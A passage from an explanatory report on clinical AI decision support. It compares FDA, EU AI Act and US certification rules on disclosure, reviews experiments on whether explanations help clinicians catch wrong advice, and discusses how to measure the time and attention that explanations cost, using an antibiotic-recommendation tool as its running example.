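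Several of its examples come in pairs, with one version that the agency leaves alone under its enforcement policy and a more urgent one that it regulates:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain from an injury or other emergency that may need immediate intervention |
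| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The cardiovascular pair is the clearest. Both versions have the same inputs, and a vendor could attach the same explanation to both, word for word. It would be adequate for the long-term version and inadequate for the 24-hour one, because the doctor using the latter might not have time to consider it. No improvement in the wording would fix that, although a much shorter explanation might make some borderline uses reviewable. (The transplant pair is less clean, since near real-time measurements may also count as a pattern and so fail Criterion 1.)

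The FDA sets no limit in minutes or hours. When asked about the 24-hour example, Deoras said that it fails because of the decision it supports, and that other software warning of harm within 24 hours would not necessarily fail. Use in acute care does not by itself make a tool a device, and an alert can qualify as a non-device if it leaves enough time to consider the recommendation. But the agency treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without giving a prediction period. This flexibility is reasonable because the time needed for review depends on the advice as well as the emergency, but it makes it hard to predict how the FDA will classify a given tool.

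It is hard to predict whether the FDA would class the antibiotic tool as a device. NICE's four-hour limit for the first dose suggests urgency, and the FDA classes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as a device. But the woman's pneumonia is of moderate severity, and the doctor can probably spare a minute. The FDA also lists software that offers guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia among the functions that can qualify as non-device software. A vendor can ask the agency for a determination. The pharmacist's use the next morning is easier to classify because nothing has to be done immediately. The time window in the use case description therefore has legal as well as clinical consequences.

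A tool that fails Criterion 4 counts as a device. It can still be sold, but the FDA can apply its device requirements, which may include clearance or approval before sale. The main safeguard for software outside the device definition is the clinician, who is supposed to check each recommendation. With an urgent tool, that responsibility shifts to the regulator, which can examine the evidence in advance. This seems right as far as it goes, because an explanation cannot protect patients if clinicians have no time to read it.

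The regulator judges a system's average performance and cannot check each recommendation. A nurse who receives a sepsis alarm may have only seconds to assess it, but if a mislabelled blood sample triggered the alarm, the name and time of that result might be enough to show her the error. Software regulated as a device does not have to satisfy Criterion 4, but there is still a clinical reason for it to provide a minimum explanation.

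The rule also gives vendors an incentive to describe a tool as intended for less urgent decisions than those it will actually be used for. A hospital should compare the intended use in the labelling with how its staff will use the tool. If a vendor describes the antibiotic tool as an aid to reviewing prescriptions but the emergency department uses it for first doses, the doctors there will not have the time that Criterion 4 assumes, and they will be relying on a tool that has not been reviewed as a device.

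### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The four criteria are the same as in the FDA's previous guidance from September 2022, but the agency now interprets them more leniently. In 2022, it said a risk score for a specific disease failed Criterion 3 because it was a specific output. Such a score still fails, but Deoras confirmed that the new enforcement policy covers it if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

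The FDA also stopped counting urgency against a tool under Criterion 3 and now counts it only under Criterion 4. The correction of 29 January deleted two leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3. The change to urgency fits the new exception, which applies only to tools that fail Criterion 3 alone. A tool that gives a single answer can therefore escape enforcement unless the decision is urgent.

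The disclosure recommendations changed the least. The agency added the advice on information overload and a request for plain-language background on the underlying sources, "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Trade secrecy is therefore not a good reason to omit the basis of a recommendation.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs treatment decisions. These duties apply in addition to device law, and the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the two as parallel requirements. A US vendor of an urgent tool undergoes device review instead of meeting Criterion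 4, whereas an EU vendor would have to undergo the review and also provide the information.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, here normally the hospital. The system must also come with instructions for use that cover its intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, input data, arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Much of this matches the FDA's list.

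Article 13 does not clearly require a system to explain individual outputs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that a tool with no such ability complies, as long as the hospital can interpret the output by other means.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Urgency is part of the context, so it can change what the provider has to show, but it does not remove the duty as it removes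 Criterion 4. The article does not specify what a doctor needs to interpret an output such as "doxycycline" correctly.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 (Baker McKenzie, *Medical device AI in limbo*, 2026) to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, so vendors of triage systems should check whether the earlier date applies to them.

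Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for these products. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then reach them only through further rules that the Commission would make under device law. The Omnibus negotiators agreed on a narrower change, a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* expects the overlap to be settled mainly in the coming revision of device law. Vendors can reasonably prepare for the content of Articles 13 and 14, since the proposal would have the Commission draw on those requirements, but they should not count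 on the wording or the date.

### US certification of health records

US health-record software has its own disclosure rules, which are about to end. ONC, the government's health information technology office, runs a voluntary certification programme that hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools.

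According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rules require a plain-language description that end users can view directly, by drilling down or through a link. In practice those end users need not include the doctor. ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) allows the developer's client, such as a hospital, to limit access to the attributes to a select group, but the developer may not make that decision. The attributes also describe the tool in general, so a doctor who read all 31 would learn nothing about the woman's allergy.

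ONC removed both the attributes and the risk-management requirement in the final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

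The observation about clinicians is plausible, but it is a weak reason for repeal. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, and some pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who can read a model card before the tool goes live, when no patient is waiting. If junior doctors don't read the card on a night shift, that is a good reason to keep it off their screens, but it has little bearing on whether the hospital should have it.

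The appeal to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many tools in a health record are not devices and the FDA does not review them before sale. Criterion 4 still gives their vendors a reason to disclose similar information, since a tool that fails it may count as a device, but no one routinely checks in advance that they have. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again at each update. When ONC first proposed the repeal, Drummond Group wrote in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that it expected contracts and market demand to keep some of the removed functions in use.

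### Information for the clinician and for the institution

The three sets of rules ask for overlapping information but differ in who should receive it, and when:

| Rules | For the clinician, with the advice | For the institution, or for the clinician to consult separately | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, Criterion 4 | Relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | Intended use, inputs, method, data and validation | Current, not binding; for software that is to stay outside the definition of a device |
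| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Whatever the person overseeing the system needs to interpret and override its output | Instructions for use | Due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| US certification rules | Nothing specific to the patient | 31 source attributes | End on 28 December 2026 |

The FDA comes closest to specifying what the doctor should see with the recommendation, but it still lets the vendor choose what to show. The other rules mostly concern information that someone should study before the hospital adopts the tool. The hospital's contract should require this information too, but showing all of it on the doctor's screen would be a mistake.

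For the antibiotic tool, a hospital committee could learn from the documentation that the model treats every penicillin allergy entry as true. The committee could then audit the hospital's own records to find out how often those entries are wrong. If they are often wrong, it can insist that the vendor display the recorded reaction with every recommendation that depends on an allergy. The junior doctor cannot work this out while seeing a patient, but she can ask the patient what happened when she took penicillin at the age of six.

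## Measuring whether an explanation improves decisions

An explanation can include everything required by the omission test and the regulators without changing any prescriptions. To find out whether the line "Recorded reaction: stomach upset, age 6" helps doctors spot mistaken allergy records, researchers have to run an experiment in which only some doctors see it.

### Comparing advice with and without the explanation

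The experiment should compare the tool's advice alone with the same advice plus the explanation. Many studies instead compare people working alone with people using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found 87 studies of this kind, and 76 of them reported positive outcomes. Such results suggest that the tools help, but the improvement may be due entirely to the advice. A group without the tool is still worth adding, because some of the doctors who accept a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake unaided.

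The test must include some wrong advice. If the tool is right in every case, the best-scoring explanation will be whichever one makes doctors agree with the tool most often. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve explanations, but this drop would not have shown up if every suggestion had been right.

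The test should include the errors that the explanation is meant to expose. For the antibiotic tool, these are wrongly recorded allergies, missing cultures and patients unlike those used to validate it. The test should also include a few cases in which every input is correct but the model is still wrong, since an explanation may make doctors more confident in an error that it cannot reveal.

The results for right and wrong advice then need separate reporting. If p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, the effect of adding an explanation on overall accuracy is:

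overall gain = p × (gain when the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (gain when the advice is wrong)

A persuasive explanation tends to make the first gain positive and the second negative, so the two can cancel out.

Numerical advice is seldom simply right or wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. They define overreliance as relying on the model when it was less accurate than the clinician, and underreliance as not relying on it when it was more accurate. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose slightly and significantly with the explanation.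 Recording each clinician's unaided answer lets researchers see what the advice changed. However, everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of any improvement.

### How averages and ratings mislead

Suppose that three groups of doctors each make 100 decisions with the antibiotic tool. The tool's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. These results are invented:

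| | Advice alone | Advice with attribution chart | Advice with recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the advice is right (of 80) | 72 | 78 | 68 |
| Correct decisions when the advice is wrong (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Average accuracy | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

A buyer who judged the explanations by average accuracy would conclude that they make no difference. Judging by trust or satisfaction would lead the buyer to choose the chart, even though doctors who use it err in 16 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong. The recorded reaction is the safest of the three if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

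Average accuracy also depends on how often the tool is right. If it were right in 95% of cases and doctors responded in the same way, the average would be 94% with the chart, 88% with the advice alone and 84% with the recorded reaction. A hospital can do this calculation for its own patients only if the study reports accuracy separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. The result would still be approximate, because doctors may become less watchful with a tool that is rarely wrong.

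Empirical studies often measure whether explanations increase clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten such studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the tool too little before. In one of the ten studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

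*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in which 87 optometrists judged which patients needed an urgent referral. They had help from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. Their accuracy was 51% without AI and 60% with it, and adding explanations did not improve it. Gomez and colleagues tested intrinsic explanations, which come from the structure of the model itself, and post-hoc explanations, which a separate method adds afterwards. Both kinds drew participants' answers closer to the AI's, and the post-hoc ones also made participants rely more on wrong recommendations.

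The study's preprint was titled *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024). Referrals were better with explainable AI than when optometrists worked alone, as the title says. The published paper instead compares explained advice with unexplained advice, and concludes that the explanations did not improve performance. Both statements fit the same data, so a buyer who reads that "explainable AI improved accuracy" should ask what it was compared with.

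### Two experiments from 2026

Two experiments published in 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether written explanations help clinicians. Both are vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written or pictured cases rather than their own patients.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists assess 20 cases each. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

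Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis-only format, which averaged 63 words and could include a brief rationale. Length does not account for the benefit, because the list of alternative diagnoses was slightly longer than the reasoning (209 words on average against 189) but raised accuracy over no AI by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Radiologists in all three AI groups rated the support as similarly helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which format improved accuracy most.

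*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reported a less favourable result. In this experiment, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered their three most likely diagnoses. All of them received a model's prediction with its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

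The prediction alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that adding explanations made physicians less accurate. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), a benefit that accuracy alone does not measure.

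Xu and colleagues also tested 623 lay people on an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. For each person, ten of the model's 12 predictions were right. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
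| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best average but harmed decisions the most when the prediction was wrong. Its average was best only because most predictions were right. By the formula above, the prediction alone would have had a better average if fewer than about 58% of predictions had been right and people had responded in the same way.

### Why the results differ

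The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, physicians only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Radiologists reading scans | Primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease |
| Cases | Short history with CT or MRI | Photograph, no history |
| Source of the explanation | GPT-4, for its own diagnosis | GPT-4V, for another model's diagnosis |
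| Advice that was right | 75% (bare diagnosis), 80% (step-by-step) | About 79% in every group |
| Gain from advice alone | 5.0 points | 25.8 points |
| Gain from advice with written explanation | 12.2 points | 17.7 points |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 (−20.7 to 4.4) |

The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so chance may be responsible for part of the disagreement.

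Another part may come from the advice itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If the diagnoses were otherwise the same, the extra right answer could have added up to 5 percentage points to the group's accuracy, depending on how many radiologists would have solved that case anyway. The step-by-step group was still ahead after adjusting for whether the advice was right.

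Spitzer and colleagues no longer found a significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning in a stricter check, which included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Accuracy was 90% with the bare diagnosis, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list, against 78% without AI. They note that the check excludes cases in which AI support made a larger difference. The percentages work out to only eight cases, and since nearly everyone with AI got them right, the advice was presumably right in most of them. The check is fairer than the main comparison, but it is small and provides little evidence about the effects of wrong advice.

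Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to judge the advice and override errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. With the list, they adopted a wrong first suggestion 63–80% of the time, perhaps because five named options make it seem that nothing is missing. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning did not help radiologists reject more errors, but it seems to have helped them accept correct diagnoses, even when the explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, 94% accepted the diagnosis, against 81% with the bare output. This reduction in underreliance is a real benefit, but it gives designers no reason to expect the reasoning to catch more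 errors than a bare diagnosis would.

It may also matter which model writes the explanation. In the dermatology experiment, a separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then had to justify it, right or wrong. GPT-4V's text could not expose a weak step in the image model's reasoning because GPT-4V had no part in that reasoning. Xu and colleagues add that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The antibiotic tool would have the same problem if its vendor used a language model to justify a drug that another model had chosen. A language model that explains its own diagnosis may do better, though its stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

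### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues report that wrong AI predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, while medical students relied on the AI more. The proposed reason is that experts check an explanation against what they know, while novices use it to form their initial opinion.

However, the physicians' resilience is hard to interpret because only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were correct without AI. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right, which was rare here. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would count as unaffected. A better measure would be how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

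Underreliance was also a large problem in this experiment, and the written explanations did not solve it. The model was right about 79% of the time, but with its help only about a third of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct. Around 60% of their three-diagnosis lists included the correct diagnosis, which suggests that physicians often added the model's answer without putting it first.

Two other studies fit the idea that explanations help specialists working in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues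 in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with unexplained advice.

But one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed had a contrasting result. Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without marks on the relevant area to 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The marks significantly improved diagnosis among the physicians without radiology training but not among the radiologists, possibly because radiologists already know where to look. If so, what an explanation adds to the user's knowledge may matter more than the user's expertise. That would also explain why the recorded reaction could help a consultant as much as a junior doctor, since neither knows what happened to the patient at the age of six.

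### When the advice appears

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half gave a diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the prediction from the start and then reconsidered the case with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, either for physicians or for lay people.

Showing physicians the AI's output first seemed to make more of them deferential, which the researchers define as never being right when the AI was wrong. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the output came with a written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

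That is plausible, but the measure is crude and noisy because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong about 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. This affects both orders equally, so it does not explain the increase. Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence in favour of early advice. In research on diagnostic support, suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards.

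A test should present the advice at the same point in the doctor's work as the real tool will. If an antibiotic tool shows doxycycline as soon as the doctor opens the record, an experiment in which doctors first write down their own choice may underestimate overreliance. Requiring doctors to do this in practice might be a good safeguard, but it adds a step for every patient.

### The average across many experiments

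The widest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered tasks inside and outside medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

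This is good evidence against assuming that an explanation will help, but it does not show that explanations have no effect. The analysis compares experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differ in their tasks, participants and models. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average could be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. That may be sensible advice for researchers, but a hospital choosing between two displays still needs to know which is better.

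A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers one reason for the variation. It found that most of the experiments did nothing to help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been correct. Explanations were associated with combined performance better than that of either the human or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany errors. This again compares different experiments, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

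If the finding holds, it matters for clinical use because clinicians often learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. A junior doctor who prescribes doxycycline at night may have finished her shift before anyone checks the allergy. If the pharmacist told her the result the next day, that might improve her use of the explanation as much as rewriting it would.

### Testing the antibiotic tool

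The designer of the antibiotic tool cannot conclude from these studies that explanations generally help or that they generally do not. The 209-word list in the radiology experiment shows that more information is not necessarily more effective. Success in radiology or dermatology also does not carry over to prescribing, where the useful information is often a fact about the patient rather than an account of the model. The designer has to measure the effect for the use case, with the doctors who will use the tool and the errors it is likely to make.

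Such a test can be fairly small if it focuses on one error. Suppose doctors catch 50% of false allergies with the advice alone, and the designer wants to know whether showing the recorded reaction raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 93 decisions in each group where the advice is wrong. If each doctor sees five such cases, each group needs 19 doctors, or about 26 if decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1.

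Five false allergies among 20 cases is far more than a doctor would see in practice, so participants may grow suspicious. Starting with a series of correct recommendations, as Dratsch and colleagues did, may reduce this suspicion. The later cases with correct advice should include patients with real allergies, to show whether the new line also leads doctors to give penicillin to allergic patients. The designer can then use the formula to convert the results to the error rate expected in the hospital.

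The vignettes must also let the doctor act on what she reads. Participants who see the recorded reaction should be able to ask the patient about it and get an answer. If a vignette only offers a choice between doxycycline and amoxicillin, a careful doctor might keep the doxycycline because she can't check the reaction, and the line reporting it would look useless.

If doctors who see the explanation on their screens catch no more false allergies than doctors who do not, the designer still has to find out why. The first group may have read the explanation and dismissed it, or never read it, and the designer cannot tell which from accuracy figures.

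## Measuring what an explanation costs in time and attention

A record of how long each doctor spent helps to distinguish doctors who skipped the explanation from those who rejected it. A doctor who prescribes one second after the recommendation appears has not read a four-line note, but one who takes fifteen seconds and still prescribes doxycycline is more likely to have read and dismissed it. The record also shows how much time the explanation takes. *Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper on how people work with AI, notes that research tends to overlook how explanations affect a decision maker's effort and fatigue.

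### Four measures of cost

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Log the time from the appearance of the advice to the decision | Why the clinician was quick or slow |
| Mental effort | Ask for ratings after a case or session, or track eye movements | Effort that the clinician has forgotten, or that leaves no trace in the gaze |
| Interruptions | Count the displays nobody asked for, and time the return to the earlier task | Mistakes in the earlier task |
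| Total over a shift | Add up the extra time across whole working days | Which patients had to wait |

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect because the software can record it. In *Efficiency of Clinical Decision Support Systems Improves with Experience*, Meulendijk, Spruit and colleagues (2016) studied a Dutch system that helps a physician and a pharmacist review an older patient's medicines. The system recorded the time of each action, so the researchers could time each step as well as the whole review. The slowest step, which took 46% of the time, was matching each drug to the disease it treated. Users did this by hand before any advice appeared. The developers later automated much of the matching. If they had known only the total time, they might have shortened the advice instead.

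Reading time can also be measured on its own, but it is less useful than total time because a clinician who reads an explanation may skip other work as a result. An explanation's effect on time is therefore the difference in total time between advice with it and advice without it. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and over 30 on the output of another method, AraucanaXAI, but they were thinking aloud, which slows people down.

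Clinicians can take more or less time with explained advice than with unexplained advice. In the glaucoma study described earlier, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, unexplained advice cut the optometrists' average time per referral by a fifth, but advice with either kind of explanation cut it by only about 6%. The six ophthalmologists in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease significantly faster with explained advice than with unexplained advice or none. An explanation can save time if it replaces work the clinician would otherwise do, such as searching a photograph for small lesions. The text about the woman's penicillin reaction replaces no such work, so it can only add time.

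Mental effort is harder to measure than time. Researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A related measure is how understandable users find the tool. In a breast cancer study, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians rated a version with detailed explanations about 0.46 points less understandable (p = 0.013) than the reference version, which averaged about 3.2. The researchers suspect that the extra information confused people.

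Eye tracking measures attention without relying on memory. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health industry website, the melanoma study with 76 dermatologists counted how often their gaze settled on a point, which happens more in difficult cases. In those cases, the count was lower with explanations than with advice alone. The drop is encouraging, but some of it could come from practice, because the dermatologists used the version without explanations first. Like a short time, a lower count is also ambiguous, because someone who has stopped checking looks around less.

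Interruptions need their own measure because they take time and attention even after the display closes. If a pop-up about one patient appears while a doctor is writing notes on another, she has to read it and then find her place again. A log that covers only the time between the pop-up appearing and her dismissing it leaves out the time she spends finding her place.

Interruptions unrelated to the tool also distort the timings. In an online experiment, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*) had to correct several implausible times by hand, and attributed most of them to participants being called away. This is why researchers often report medians. If nine cases take 20 seconds each and a phone call stretches the tenth to ten minutes, the median is 20 seconds and the mean is 78. However, medians can't be added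 up, so to estimate the total for a shift, the designer needs the mean after removing the unrelated time.

### Why efficiency is not brevity

When a language model writes the explanation, researchers can also score the text itself, without timing anyone. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, a survey of language models in clinical decision-making, give a formula that they credit to Qiu and colleagues. A second language model divides the reasoning into n steps and gives each a value e. The value is 1 if the step adds some insight, contributes to the final decision and does not repeat an earlier step, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is the share of steps that score 1:

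step efficiency = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Suppose the antibiotic tool gave this reasoning for doxycycline:

| Step | e | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amoxicillin is the usual first choice for moderate pneumonia. | 1 | Sets the starting point |
| 2. The record lists a penicillin allergy, which rules out amoxicillin. | 1 | Changes the choice |
| 3. Pneumonia can be serious in older adults. | 0 | True, but does not affect the choice |
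| 4. Doxycycline is an alternative that is not a penicillin. | 1 | Leads to the recommendation |
| 5. Because of the allergy, the patient should not have amoxicillin. | 0 | Repeats step 2 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. Deleting steps 3 and 5 improves the text and raises the score to 1.0. But deleting steps 1 and 2 as well leaves the score at 1.0, even though the doctor would no longer learn that the recommendation depends on an allergy. The formula measures what share of the text is useful and does not account for missing information.

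The measure could even penalize the most useful line. Suppose the tool adds to the three good steps that the recorded reaction was a stomach upset at the age of six. That line casts doubt on doxycycline, so a strict judge might give it 0 for not contributing to the final decision, lowering the score from 1.0 to 0.75. A designer who uses this measure should tell the judging model to count reasons for doubt as contributions. The score also depends on how the judge divides the text, and a step of fifty words counts the same as a step of five. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that language models have reliability problems when used as judges.

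A rubric from September 2026 handles missing information better. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, have human raters score a language model's written reasoning from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, one of which is efficiency. They state that efficiency "should not be equated with brevity", and that extra text should not lose marks if it clarifies uncertainty, safety, the evidence that separates one option from another, or the link between a finding and a decision. The raters do not estimate what percentage of the text is unnecessary. They judge whether the unnecessary text gets in the reader's way:

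- A score of 1 means that repetition or irrelevant material substantially obscures the important content.
- A score of 3 means that the redundancy is noticeable, but the reader can still find and use the important reasoning.
- A score of 5 means that every substantive step has a clear clinical purpose and the text leaves out nothing needed for interpretation, uncertainty or safety.

Completeness has a separate score. Reasoning gets 2 for completeness if it omits one critical component and the conclusion is materially weaker as a result. A rater could fairly give the explanation "Doxycycline: penicillin allergy" 4 for efficiency, because it contains no padding, but 2 for completeness, because the doctor can't tell from it that the allergy may be false. The four-line note from the omission test takes longer to read but would score at least as well on both.

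A text that omits something important cannot get 5 for either effectiveness or efficiency. This fits ISO's definition of efficiency, but it means one omission can lower both scores. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores. Neither the rubric nor the formula involves a reader, so a designer can use them to compare drafts but still has to time doctors reading the explanations.

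### Time when clinicians agree and when they disagree

Wysocki and colleagues timed clinicians using CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three clinicians decided on ten invented cases. For the first five they saw the recommendation and a severity score on a coloured bar. For the other five they also saw an explanation, which consisted of a SHAP chart and a plot placing the patient among earlier patients. These were the median times per case:

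| | Clinician agreed with the tool | Clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and score | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

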